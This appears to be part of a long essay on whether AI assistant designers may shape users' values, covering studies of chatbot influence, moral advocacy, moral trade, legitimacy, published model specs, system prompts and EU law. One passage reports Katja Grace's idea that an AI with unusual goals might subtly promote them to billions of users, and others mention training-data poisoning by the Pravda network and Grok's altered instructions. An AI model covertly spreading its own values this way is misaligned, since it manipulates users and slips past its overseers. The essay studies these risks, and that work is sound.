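This finding gives a reason to doubt that disclosure will solve the problem. Disclosure still lets a user object or switch the assistant off, but it may not help her discount the influence while she keeps using it, because she can't easily tell which of her sentences she would have written without it. However, the finding concerns attitudes on social issues and doesn't show that warnings fail to protect people's values.

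### Looking for distorted values in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary chatbot use, rather than experiments in which researchers tell a chatbot to persuade. They analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations instead of people. A small model first discarded those with no obvious relevance, and a larger one rated each of the remaining 110,000 or so for several kinds of risk, from none to severe.

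One of these risks was that a conversation would distort the user's *value judgements*, meaning judgements of what is good, right or worth prioritising. The researchers counted a judgement as distorted if it departed from the person's own values, by which they meant deep principles that guide someone across many situations. A transcript rarely shows a user's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, which arises when a user hands moral judgement over to the AI.

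The instructions for the rating model illustrate what counts as distortion. If a user worries about a friend in an abusive relationship, and over ten messages the AI asks what matters to him until he reaches his own conclusion, there is no distortion, even if his view has changed. If a user torn between art and engineering asks once what to do, and the AI flatly tells her that her parents are right and art leads to unemployment, the rating is moderate, because so much is at stake. If a user asks forty times whether he is a good person, the rating is severe. The AI may agree with a judgement a user has already made, but giving its own independent verdict on her husband's character counts as distortion. Reassuring someone in a crisis is acceptable, and pushback from the user lowers the rating.

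Like Ammann's criterion of self-determination, this scheme is based on the user's part in the process, not on the conclusion. It can misclassify people who are persuaded by good reasons, since a user who says "you're right" five times may have thought hard about each point. Because it excludes simple agreement, it also doesn't cover cases where an assistant makes a user's existing prejudices harder to give up.

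According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, only about one conversation in 2,100 had severe potential for distorted value judgements, compared with one in 1,300 for distorted beliefs about reality and one in 6,000 for actions that might not express the user's values. An assistant with 100 million conversations a day would still have nearly 48,000 with severe potential for distorted value judgements. Potential for distortion was far more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About 8 per cent of these showed at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of conversations about software development. Typically, users asked for a moral verdict on someone in their lives, and the AI gave one.

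The researchers also looked for distortion that had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, such as users who sent a message the AI had written and then said it didn't sound like them. They found no distorted value judgements. As they acknowledge, this is weak evidence that none occurred, because their method depended on users recognising the harm and saying so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed might have no complaint, like the student who came to prefer videos. The researchers also had no confirmed example to check this part of their method against.

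In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations rated by users, those with at least moderate potential for distorted value judgements received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training an assistant on such ratings might therefore make it more likely to give moral verdicts. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged such behaviour much.

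We can learn little about the food assistant from these rates. A user who asks for a chicken recipe and gets a sentence about cages hasn't left any judgement to the assistant, so the conversation would probably be rated mild at most. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it could miss the gradual effect of an assistant that mentioned hens once a month.

### Years, defaults and whole populations

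None of these studies followed people through years of daily use. In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade, but a company's default instructions may never do so. The nearest evidence on defaults is Rahman and colleagues' experiment, in which the effect of supposedly neutral chatbots soon faded. All the experiments compared individuals, so they did not measure how those people may go on to influence their families and friends.

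A better study would compare the options that the food assistant's designers face. Researchers could randomly assign consenting new users to a version that mentions farming unprompted, one that discusses it only on request, or one that steers the conversation back to cooking. None would be instructed to persuade. Every six months for several years, people outside the company would ask users to judge cases the assistant had never raised, and to say what they would give up to help hens. They would also test what users knew about farming, to separate changes in values from changes in beliefs. Halfway through, some users would switch versions, to show whether any effect fades once its cause is gone.

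To measure the effect across a population, the researchers could assign versions of the assistant to whole towns and survey residents who don't use it. A man who doesn't use the assistant may still eat what his wife cooks from its suggestions and hear what she now thinks of battery farms. This study would still only compare one default with another, and the people who agreed to take part might differ from those who never look at a settings page.

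The main obstacle is the number of people a study would need. Suppose 5 per cent of users would come to care noticeably more about animals over the period anyway, and the unprompted line about farming raises this to 5.1 per cent, or one extra user in a thousand. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 750,000 people in each group, and more if they assigned whole towns rather than individuals. A university could hardly recruit that many, but a company with 300 million users could. A study of a few thousand people would probably miss the effect, even if including the line by default changed the values of 300,000 of the company's users.

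## When rival efforts to influence values cancel out

If a study showed that one line about farming had changed the values of 300,000 users, poultry producers would probably want to respond, perhaps by paying a rival company to have its assistant praise family farms. After a few years, the public might be about as concerned for hens as it was at the start, even though both sides had spent a great deal of money.

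### The debate over moral advocacy

*Moral advocacy* is a deliberate effort to spread values, often in the hope of affecting the distant future. In April 2013 Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argued that it could do more good than trying to prevent human extinction. He imagined *N* people competing to shape the future, *U* of whom share some unusual value. Humanity survives with probability *P*, and if it does, their value gets a share *U*/*N* of the future. The value's expected share is therefore *P* × *U*/*N*, which rises by 1 per cent if either *P* or *U* does. But if the value has only 5,000 supporters, raising *U* by 1 per cent takes fifty converts. Tomasik guessed that an organisation with several million dollars would be lucky to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 per cent, but could plausibly increase its cause's supporters by 1 to 10 per cent.

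Christiano replied in June 2013 with *Against moral advocacy*, which considered attempts to make people care more about animals, God or their ancestors, so that the change would last and eventually affect how society uses its resources. He found this far-fetched, but he mainly argued that it wouldn't be particularly desirable even if it worked. His best-known reason is that when one group spreads its values, other groups spread opposing ones, and little changes overall. He also expected much of any success to fade. He thought persuading another 10 per cent of the world to share his values would increase the value of the future by less than 1 per cent.

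Tomasik's calculation assumes that everyone else's behaviour stays the same. If 5,000 people who want more concern for hens and 5,000 who want less all act on it, both groups may gain nothing. Tomasik later added a note disagreeing with his essay insofar as it encouraged people to defect in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both compete than if both cooperate. He had come to find the strategic value of compromise more persuasive. He still thought everyone should welcome efforts to help people discover what they care about through arguments and thought experiments.

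In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017), Baumann surveyed both sides and remained mildly optimistic about advocacy. He pointed out that values are almost never exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimise everyone's welfare. He accepted that advocacy can provoke a backlash, as the Westboro Baptist Church's campaign against gay people may have done. But he knew of no movement opposed to concern for animals, and he thought the main obstacle to spreading his own values was that few people are strongly altruistic or reflect much on philosophy.

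This is plausible for someone who spreads values by writing essays, which poultry producers can safely ignore. They would find it much harder to ignore a default that reached 300 million people, so the lack of organised opposition so far is weak evidence of how they would respond to such a default.

### A model of the contest

Suppose two groups want to influence how a population's values develop, and full influence is worth 100 to each. Each gets a share of the influence equal to its share of total spending, or half if neither spends anything. Spending includes money, staff time and lost goodwill. A group's net result is the value of its share minus what it spent.

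If both groups spend 25, each gets half the influence, worth 50, and nets 25. Neither can do better by changing only its own spending. A group that raised its spending to 30 would get about 54.5 per cent of the influence and net 24.5, and one that cut it to 20 would net 24.4. The best response to a rival who spends *y* is 10√*y* − *y*, and 25 is the only positive amount that is the best response to itself.

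If neither group had spent anything, each would still have had half the influence and would have netted 50. Influence itself is zero-sum here, but competing for it uses up half of what was at stake. An agreement not to compete would also be hard to keep, because if one group spent nothing, the other could get all the influence by spending 1 and net 99.

The table shows how the outcome changes with more groups, unequal budgets, or people who are harder to influence. Where two groups have different results, the first group's result is listed first.

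| Situation | Spending | Share of influence | Net result | Net result if nobody spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups | 25 each | 50% each | 25 each | 50 each |
| Four equal groups | 18.75 each | 25% each | 6.25 each | 25 each |
| Ten equal groups | 9 each | 10% each | 1 each | 10 each |
| Second group can afford only 9 | 21 and 9 | 70% and 30% | 49 and 21 | 50 each |
| Second group can afford only 4 | 16 and 4 | 80% and 20% | 64 and 16 | 50 each |
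| People respond less to spending | 12.5 each | 50% each | 37.5 each | 50 each |
| People already lean 4 to 1 towards the first group | 16 each | 80% and 20% | 64 and 4 | 80 and 20 |

When ten groups compete, they use up nine-tenths of what is at stake. Unequal budgets reduce this waste but also weaken the case for a truce. A group whose rival can spend only 4 nets 64 by competing but would net 50 under a truce, so it has no selfish reason to agree to one.

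The last two rows adapt a model from *Contested Persuasion*, by the economists Skaperdas and Vaidya, in which two sides present evidence to someone who updates her beliefs but doesn't ask why each side chose to show her that evidence. How far her beliefs move depends on the ratio between the two bodies of evidence, raised to some power. In the row where people respond less, that power is a half, so a group that spends four times as much as its rival is only twice as persuasive. Truth also matters in the model, because the side that is right may find it easier to produce evidence. This advantage may be small if the audience is poorly informed, and it is unclear what it would amount to in a dispute about how much a hen's suffering matters.

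The simple model also assumes that each group sees no value in its rival's influence. If the groups' values aren't exact opposites, a point Baumann raises, competing is still wasteful but much less so. Suppose each group thinks a world guided entirely by the other's values would be 60 per cent as good as one guided by its own. Winning then adds only 40, so each group spends 10 and nets 70, compared with 80 if neither had spent anything.

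### Why indifference can intensify the contest

Dai saw people's weak preferences about how their values change as an opportunity for designers, but every designer has that opportunity, as do advertisers and governments. Suppose that users who take little care to protect their values respond fully to spending, as in the first row, and more careful users respond less, as in the sixth. Two rivals would then spend 25 each to influence the careless users, compared with 12.5 each for the careful ones, and each would still have half the influence. A designer gains from users' indifference mainly if rivals are slow to notice it, or if early influence is hard to reverse.

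Someone can be indifferent to how her values change and still have firm values now. In the last row of the table, both groups spend less when people already lean one way, because extra effort achieves less. Skaperdas and Vaidya report a similar finding by the economist Roger Congleton, who showed in 1991 that evenly matched rivals tend to spend less when their audience has strong convictions.

Congleton's result assumes that the rivals treat people's convictions as fixed. If they can also try to change those convictions, they may spend more. An assistant that persuades Irene not to worry about how she might change also makes her easier for every other company to influence.

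Efforts that cancel out on average can still have large effects on individuals. Suppose half the population uses an assistant that encourages concern for hens, and the other half uses one that discourages it. Average concern may stay the same while the two halves grow further apart.

### Rivals that already exist

Governments already try to influence what AI systems express. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user's prompt calls for those judgements or the user can readily see them.

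The American order covers what developers intend. It could count against a company that tried to make federal employees care about hens, if the company hid this aim and the government considered it ideological. It less clearly covers a company that foresaw the effect of a cheerful line about chicken but kept the line because users liked it. The order applies to what the government buys, though a company might find it cheaper to build one model for all its customers. The Chinese and American rules pull in different directions but mostly reach different people, so they do little to cancel each other out.

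A company can change what its chatbot promotes by editing a few sentences of instructions. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and said it would publish the instructions in future. In July, after receiving a new instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok posted praise of Hitler. xAI then removed the instruction. These episodes show how little effort an attempt to influence values can take, though not that anyone's values changed. The main risk to a company is losing trust if people notice, so a company that cares little about trust has less reason to hold back from competing.

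People outside a company can also try to influence its models. A pro-Russian network of websites known as Pravda has published millions of articles that very few people appear to read. Some researchers suspect that its operators want AI systems to absorb the articles in training or find them when searching the web. Researchers disagree about how much this has affected chatbots' answers, and the answers in dispute mostly concern facts rather than values.

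Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, has suggested that an AI with unusual goals might promote them openly or subtly, rather than hide them until it was powerful enough to take over the world, as people often worry it would. She thinks this might work better for an AI that is eloquent but far from that powerful. If it wanted red vertical stripes near the letter X, for example, it could design an appealing flag or coin some slang. If it talked with billions of people every day, it could take its values for granted or imply that admired people shared them. It might expect to gain as much from a lasting 1 per cent of influence as from a 1 per cent chance of taking over. Grace said she hadn't thought the idea through in detail, and thought such influence might be harmless if people also benefited from it. Such an AI would be an especially difficult rival for others trying to influence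 values, because it could promote its own in conversations it was already having.

### When one designer holds back

A designer might accept all this and still feel obliged to compete, because if careful companies refuse to influence people's values, careless ones may do it instead. In the model, a group that puts in no effort can lose all its influence to a rival that puts in one unit of effort. This exaggerates the danger, because people's parents, friends and habits still influence them when a company holds back. But some form of the worry is reasonable if many people rely on AI systems for advice.

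A company can do a lot for its users without steering them, such as pointing out when another company's sales agent is exploiting someone's loneliness, or answering a misleading claim about farming when a user asks about it. Its restraint also doesn't automatically give a rival more influence over its users. A woman who talks mostly with the food assistant won't hear more from other chatbots just because hers doesn't campaign about hens. Restraint has a bigger downside in politics, because laws depend on everyone's votes and a rival that persuades only its own users can still change the law for everyone.

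Anyone who thinks the other side is unscrupulous can also use this argument. Poultry producers could cite the food assistant's campaign as a reason for their own, and each side might believe it was only defending itself.

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) proposes that groups with opposing values should cooperate first and temporarily withdraw their help if others don't reciprocate, because similar strategies do well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. This is good advice when each side can see what the other is doing. People noticed that Grok kept bringing up South Africa because it did so crudely, but they might take years to notice an assistant that mentioned hens once a month. Without outside tests, a company could easily mistake a cooperative rival for a cheating one, or keep cooperating with a rival that cheats.

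### Gains that don't come at a rival's expense

Tomasik thinks an activist who persuades supporters of the death penalty to oppose it may do more than move people from one side to the other. If she uses evidence and clear reasoning, she may also leave them better informed, which most of them would welcome. If she uses deceptive images or ominous music, her side gains at the expense of people who would have objected. Two rival groups that use underhanded methods could therefore both benefit by cancelling some of their campaigns, while groups that improve the debate have a reason to continue even if public opinion ends up evenly split.

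This gives the food assistant's designers more room to influence users' values than the simple model does. A user who reads a fair account of how farms keep hens, and is glad to have read it, has gained something even if she later reads an equally good defence of farming and changes her mind back. If each assistant had only influenced her mood, both conversations would have wasted her time.

Tomasik imagines Farmer Joe, who believes that Black Americans should be slaves and doesn't want anyone to change his mind, even with good arguments. By Tomasik's account, persuading Joe technically harms him, but any compromise would be almost entirely on the terms of slavery's opponents, because they have far more power than Joe. This gives the right result today, but for a poor reason, since a compromise based on power would have favoured the slaveholders in 1750. Such a compromise also offers hens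 nothing except through people who care about them, so some of those people may reasonably prefer to keep campaigning.

Making it easier for people to protect themselves against manipulation can help the rivals as well as their users. In the model, making people less responsive to spending raises the net result for each of two equally matched groups from 25 to 37.5, because both have less reason to compete. Evenly matched companies should therefore be willing to support a filter that users get by default. A much richer company might resist it, because if its rival can afford to spend only 4, the same change lowers the richer group's net result from 64 to about 51.

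Research into how values change is harder to classify as zero-sum or not. A method for detecting slow influence would help users notice that they had become more callous, but a company could use the same method to learn which sentences had made them callous. Christiano thought such research was a reasonable way to improve the future. Whether it is zero-sum probably depends on who can use the results. For example, a company could publish what it learns about protecting users, which would benefit people generally, but keep secret what it learns about influencing them, so that only the company benefits.

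### Bargains between people with different values

Even groups that want opposite things can sometimes do better by compromising than by fighting. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering in them. Each side values complete victory at 100 and has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 50 to each. But the ecologists may care most about large animals and the variety of species, and the welfarists may be content to remove most of the suffering elsewhere. A compromise in which each side gives up what matters less to it could then be worth 60 to each.

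The philosopher Toby Ord named such deals and developed a theory of them in *Moral Trade* (2015). He defines *moral trade* as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for a large gain by their own standards, and neither has to change the other's mind.

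In another example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. A colleague points out that the donations will largely cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, which they both support. The deal still works if their budgets differ. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could redirect $1,000 each and he could give the other $9,000 to gun control. It can even work if they disagree about which charity is more effective. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then expects the two $1,000 donations to have the same net effect as giving $500 to their own side. So each should prefer to send $2,000 to Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

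An animal charity and a poultry trade association could make a similar bargain over the food assistant. They could both put their money towards preventing food poisoning instead of paying to influence what the assistant says about chicken. Two AI companies could agree that neither will use its defaults to promote its founders' favourite causes.

Ord sees trust as the main practical obstacle. Each side needs *factual trust* that the other is keeping its promise, which is difficult if the promise concerns a chatbot's instructions. Outside tests could help, as could money that either side would forfeit by cheating. Each side also needs *counterfactual trust* that the other wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. Paul may have been about to give up meat anyway, and a company might announce a campaign about hens that it never intended to run, just to be paid for dropping it. Ord thinks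 that contracts can do little about this problem and that it gets worse in long agreements, because people find it harder to predict what they would otherwise have done.

The best-known moral trades are exchanges of votes. During the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair helped people in different states find someone to swap with. In 2000, a supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely fought state could vote for Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. In 2012, the website Repledge planned to match Republican and Democratic donations against each other and send the matched money to charity. Its founder asked the US Federal Election Commission for legal advice, but the commissioners tied 3 to 3, and the site closed before any trades took place. Ord thought a site that matched donations outside elections, such as those for and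 against gun control, might avoid this legal problem.

Some evidence suggests that people would accept these deals. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025), an early draft, describes two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Respondents considered redirecting donations away from opposing political parties, or from opposing sides of the abortion debate. Large majorities seemed open to such trades, though fewer accepted them over abortion, and agreeing in a survey is easier than keeping a promise for a year. People with strong views, who presumably do most of the campaigning, were also less willing to agree. Their main practical concern was whether the other side would keep its word, followed by discomfort with treating principles as tradable. When Pelc tried to make the idea seem normal by mentioning that legislators trade votes, people became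 less willing.

Pelc also points out that moral trade, unlike ordinary trade, can leave someone wishing her trading partner had different values. Someone who likes raspberries benefits when her neighbour prefers blueberries, because they can swap. Victoria benefits from her deal with Paul, but she would rather he cared about animals, since he would then give up meat without being paid. She therefore still has a reason to try to change his values after the deal.

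## Who could authorise designers to shape values

If an animal charity and a poultry association negotiated what the food assistant says about chicken, both might be satisfied, but the assistant's 300 million users would have had no part in the deal. Even if every later conversation were honest and easy to end, a user could still ask what gave anyone the right to decide this for her.

The philosopher Seth Lazar treats this as a separate question in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024). He argues that people who hold power over others must show that they use it for acceptable ends, exercise it in the right way, and are the right people to hold it. Members of the community must also be able to check this for themselves. A company with a sensible but secret policy on hens would not meet this last requirement.

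A company could try to base its authority to shape values on its users' consent, their freedom to go elsewhere, a democratic decision, or reasons that people with different values can accept.

### Consent and the freedom to leave

Henry had considered the question and didn't mind, so he could permit a line about farming in his own recipes. To rely on permission like his, the company would have to tell each user what it hoped to change, how, and by roughly how much. It would also have to give the same recipes to people who refused, and ask again whenever its aims changed. A paragraph in the terms of service doesn't meet any of these requirements.

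Even perfect consent from users doesn't cover the effects on everyone else. If 100 million users agree to care more about hens, some farmers will lose their contracts and a ban on cages may pass, though the farmers agreed to nothing. People often affect others this way without needing their permission, as when someone becomes a vegetarian and the butcher loses a customer. The difference here is that a single company is aiming at the total effect. A user can consent to the change in her own values, but that doesn't authorise the company to decide how a whole public's values change. Consent seems enough for a feature that people ask for, but not for a default.

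The company might answer that nobody votes on a newspaper's editorial line, and that anyone who dislikes its assistant can use another one. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic and helped write the document that describes how its assistant Claude should behave, supports part of this answer. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026), he argued, speaking only for himself, that publishing such documents helps users choose between AIs, especially if companies take many different approaches. Anthropic gave informed choice as one reason for publishing its own document.

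For this to work, assistants have to differ on the matter in question, and users have to be able to see the difference and switch easily. Readers can usually tell a newspaper's politics from its front page, but it is much harder for users to notice that an assistant mentions hens once a month. The six models that Hewitt and colleagues tested also shifted opinions in similar ways.

In 1748 David Hume ridiculed the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He wrote that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep doesn't accept the captain's rule by staying aboard when his only way off is to jump into the sea. Leaving an app is far easier, but a user whom the assistant has already changed may no longer want to. The farmer who lost his contract never had an account, so leaving was not an option for him.

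### Votes and shared reasons

A democratic decision would at least include the farmer. It would require designers to follow rules that other people made and can repeal, even when the designers think the rules are foolish. But the assistant's users live in many countries, and a majority in one has no obvious right to decide for users in another. Some governments that already steer what AI systems express don't answer to voters. Many liberals also think that even an elected government shouldn't set out to change its citizens' values. If a majority voted to make a religious minority less devout, the vote wouldn't make the project acceptable. A vote would also leave out hens and people not yet born.

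Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. He considers several ways to find such principles. One is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, meaning principles, perhaps including human rights, that people accept for different reasons. Another is to ask what principles people would choose if, as in Rawls's thought experiment, they didn't know their own place in society. A third is to combine people's actual views by voting or a similar method.

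A designer relying on overlapping consensus would have to defend each default with reasons that a vegetarian and a poultry farmer could both accept. They could agree that an assistant shouldn't lie about farms, and probably that it should answer a user who asks how hens live, but they wouldn't agree that users ought to care more about hens. Rawls's thought experiment seems to help the vegetarian more, since someone who might turn out to be a hen would surely want people to care about hens. But the farmer will reply that hens aren't members of society, so nobody has to imagine being one.

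Even if everyone accepts the reasons for an action, that doesn't settle who may take it. A man may be able to prove that his neighbour's fence is in the wrong place and still have no right to pull it down. Likewise, if everyone agreed that people should think harder about animals, it would still be unclear why this company, rather than a school or a public broadcaster, should prompt them to do so. To have full authority, a company would probably need shared reasons for its policy, a public rule allowing it to act on them, and users who could refuse. It is hard to see how any company could meet all three conditions for a value as disputed as concern for hens.

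### When the influence produces the approval

Consenting, leaving, voting and accepting reasons all depend on people's judgement, which an assistant may already have changed. Suppose 40 per cent of users initially approve of a company's policy of having its assistant encourage concern for hens. If the assistant wins over a quarter of the others within a year, approval rises to 55 per cent, and the company can announce that most users support the policy. Such a shift is plausible in the short term. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI won over nearly half of those who had opposed a policy, though most of its effect on opinions later faded.

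The circularity matters little when the influence is weak. If the assistant changes the minds of one user in a thousand, it can shift each side's share of a vote by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Approval is least trustworthy when the influence is strong, which is also when a company most needs authority.

For a similar problem in politics, the philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. He had coercive power in mind. Applied to every kind of influence, the principle would discount too much, including the approval of schooling that schools themselves produce. Williams also proposed a gentler test, which is whether people would keep a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. A woman who learns that a teacher taught her to value evidence probably won't mind, but a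 user who learns that her AI assistant brought up hens whenever she was tired might be furious. However, a thorough enough influence could also make her stop minding how it had worked.

The company could avoid some of the circularity by asking people before the policy starts, when their answers couldn't be a product of it, although earlier assistants might have influenced them. But the people asked would be judging a change they hadn't experienced, and people who joined later wouldn't have been asked. Approval of one line about cages also wouldn't cover whatever the company learned to do with five more years of data. Approval in advance therefore needs a stated aim and method, and an expiry date.

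Independent reviewers could then check that the company kept to those terms. They would need access to its instructions and test results, and the company must not be able to fire them. Ideally, some of them wouldn't use the assistant. But confirming that the company complied wouldn't show that anyone was entitled to shape people's values in this way.

Making the policy reversible helps less than it seems to. The company can quickly remove the policy, but the 300,000 people whose values it changed will keep their new values, and changing them back would take another campaign. An expiry date doesn't help much either, since by then the policy will have influenced many of the people who review it.

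The company could deal with the problem most directly by keeping a random group of users on a version without the line about farming and asking both groups whether the policy should continue. If 60 per cent of exposed users approve and only 50 per cent of the others do, the policy has produced part of its own support. With about 390 people in each group, the company would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size. It could promise beforehand to follow the unexposed group's verdict.

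That promise would have a drawback, because people who have never thought about hens aren't obviously better judges than people who have thought about them for a year. Nobody could tell from the gap between the two groups whether exposure misled users or taught them something. The groups will also talk to each other. Still, a company whose policy won majorities in both groups would have a good reply to the charge that it created its own support.

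### What companies let their models do

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. In June 2026, it said that Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, good arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning. Anthropic treated it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it was influencing someone, or if Claude expected the person to be upset to find out.

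Anthropic also argues for restraint because Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Claude may still share its views and say when claims are false, but by default it should give balanced information on political questions and not share its opinions on issues such as abortion.

These rules exclude a hidden campaign about hens, but they don't settle whether Claude may add a line about cages to a recipe. Anthropic wants Claude to volunteer information that a user would want, and includes animal welfare among the values Claude should weigh when it considers possible harm. It also considers it a fault to lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance. Claude has to judge whether the line about cages is information the user would want or a lecture. Businesses that build products on Claude can change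 some of its defaults. For example, they can turn off balanced treatment of controversial topics so that Claude gives one-sided arguments for debate practice, but they can't have Claude psychologically manipulate users against the users' own interests.

Anthropic does want AIs to have one kind of positive influence, on how people think. It hopes they will help people "be smarter and saner" and reflect, including about ethics, in ways those people would endorse. Someone who distrusts prolonged reflection might not welcome this.

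OpenAI's corresponding document, the *Model Spec* (2025), combines platform-level rules with defaults that developers or users can override. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an OpenAI post about an earlier version, says that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), objectivity is one of the defaults, and only an explicit instruction can override it, so that any change is visible. But a developer can give that instruction, and the user may never see it.

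For its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages. It also says it aims to optimise answers for users' benefit rather than for revenue. The first promise covers only intended effects.

OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative, because the company would then be judging morality "at a very broad level". In one of its examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business. By the same reasoning, someone who asks how to roast a chicken should simply get the recipe.

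Staff have the final say at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final version. Anthropic expects to revise its constitution. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi objects that the document doesn't identify who is in charge of changes or who must approve them, but accepts that it is too early to make it hard to amend. Outsiders can also advise, and Willison (2026) noticed that the constitution's acknowledgements list fifteen external contributors who helped review the text, two of them Catholic clergy.

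Several Claude models also contributed to the constitution, and Anthropic says it will seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it. But Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution, so Claude's agreement with it is another case where influence produces approval.

Anthropic's constitution includes questions for judging whether a use of power is legitimate: whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the powerful to account, and whether they act openly. Publishing the document counts in Anthropic's favour on openness. Accountability is weaker, because critics and customers can complain but only regulators could force a change.

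### Asking the public

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how their models should behave. Anthropic ran *Collective Constitutional AI* in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. OpenAI published results from its *collective alignment* work in 2025.

| | Collective Constitutional AI | Collective alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,000 American adults | Just over 1,000 people in 19 countries |
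| What they did | Proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals | Ranked several possible answers to contested requests and explained their choices |
| How the company used the results | Trained an experimental model on rules with broad support | Compared the rankings with the Model Spec and drafted changes where they differed |
| What changed | Added a principle about disability to the constitution for Claude 3 | Adopted some clarifications to the Model Spec and declined or postponed other proposals |

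Anthropic's participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software grouped people who voted alike, so the organisers could pick out statements that appealed to more than one group. About half of the ideas in the resulting list matched Anthropic's constitution at the time. The public's list emphasised objectivity and accessibility more. A model trained on the public's list performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's constitution and showed less social bias in tests.

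The members of the public OpenAI consulted mostly agreed with its Model Spec. Where they didn't, the company decided what to do. For instance, it declined to let models produce tailored political content by default, because of the risk of individualised persuasion on a large scale. That was probably wise, given how persuasive AI can be, but it also shows that the public had no power to decide.

A well-chosen sample of 1,000 people can represent a large population reasonably well. But its members can't authorise much if the company picks the questions and decides which answers to adopt. Neither exercise was designed to establish whether a company may try to change what its users care about. By 2025, some participants may have been using chatbots for two or three years, which could have influenced their views on how chatbots should behave.

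### What users can see and contest

Users who read these documents learn a company's general aims but may still not know about the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, which take precedence over what users type. A sentence telling the food assistant to mention hens would probably go there. For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) collected 1,309 system prompts and surveyed 109 people about them. Only 32 of the 202 prompts for general or adaptable systems came from official sources. The other 170 came from public collections, whose contributors had extracted many of them from products that keep them hidden.

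Most companies keep their prompts confidential, and many instruct their models not to reveal them. They have some good reasons, such as making safeguards harder to get around, but secrecy also leads users to misunderstand the assistant. Neumann and colleagues point out that people may attribute an assistant's behaviour to the model itself when it comes from an instruction that someone could quickly change. Within months, Anthropic's published prompts for Claude went from permitting some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic content of this kind.

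The people surveyed overwhelmingly wanted to know about system prompts and have meaningful control over them, though what they counted as meaningful depended on which aspect of the system a prompt governed. They cared especially about privacy and freedom from bias. The sample was small, and the researchers explained system prompts to participants before asking about them, so some answers may have been first impressions. Some products let users write their own standing instructions, but these rank below the company's, which users often can't read. A user who can't read the company's instructions can't give informed consent to a line about hens, compare the assistant with its rivals on this point, or make the checks that Lazar requires.

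### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
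3. People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It, too, applies only if the system distorts behaviour and the harm is significant.

An effect is enough to meet the second condition, so a company can't escape the ban merely by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. The Act's preamble adds that the harm need not be intended either. The law is stricter on this point than OpenAI's promise about objectivity, although lawyers could still argue over the word "purposefully" in the first condition.

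An assistant that told a lonely man made-up stories of cruelty late at night might well meet all four conditions, if they led him to stop eating properly and made him ill. One true sentence about farming each month would probably meet none of them. It deceives nobody, and after five years there may be no decision that anyone could trace to it.

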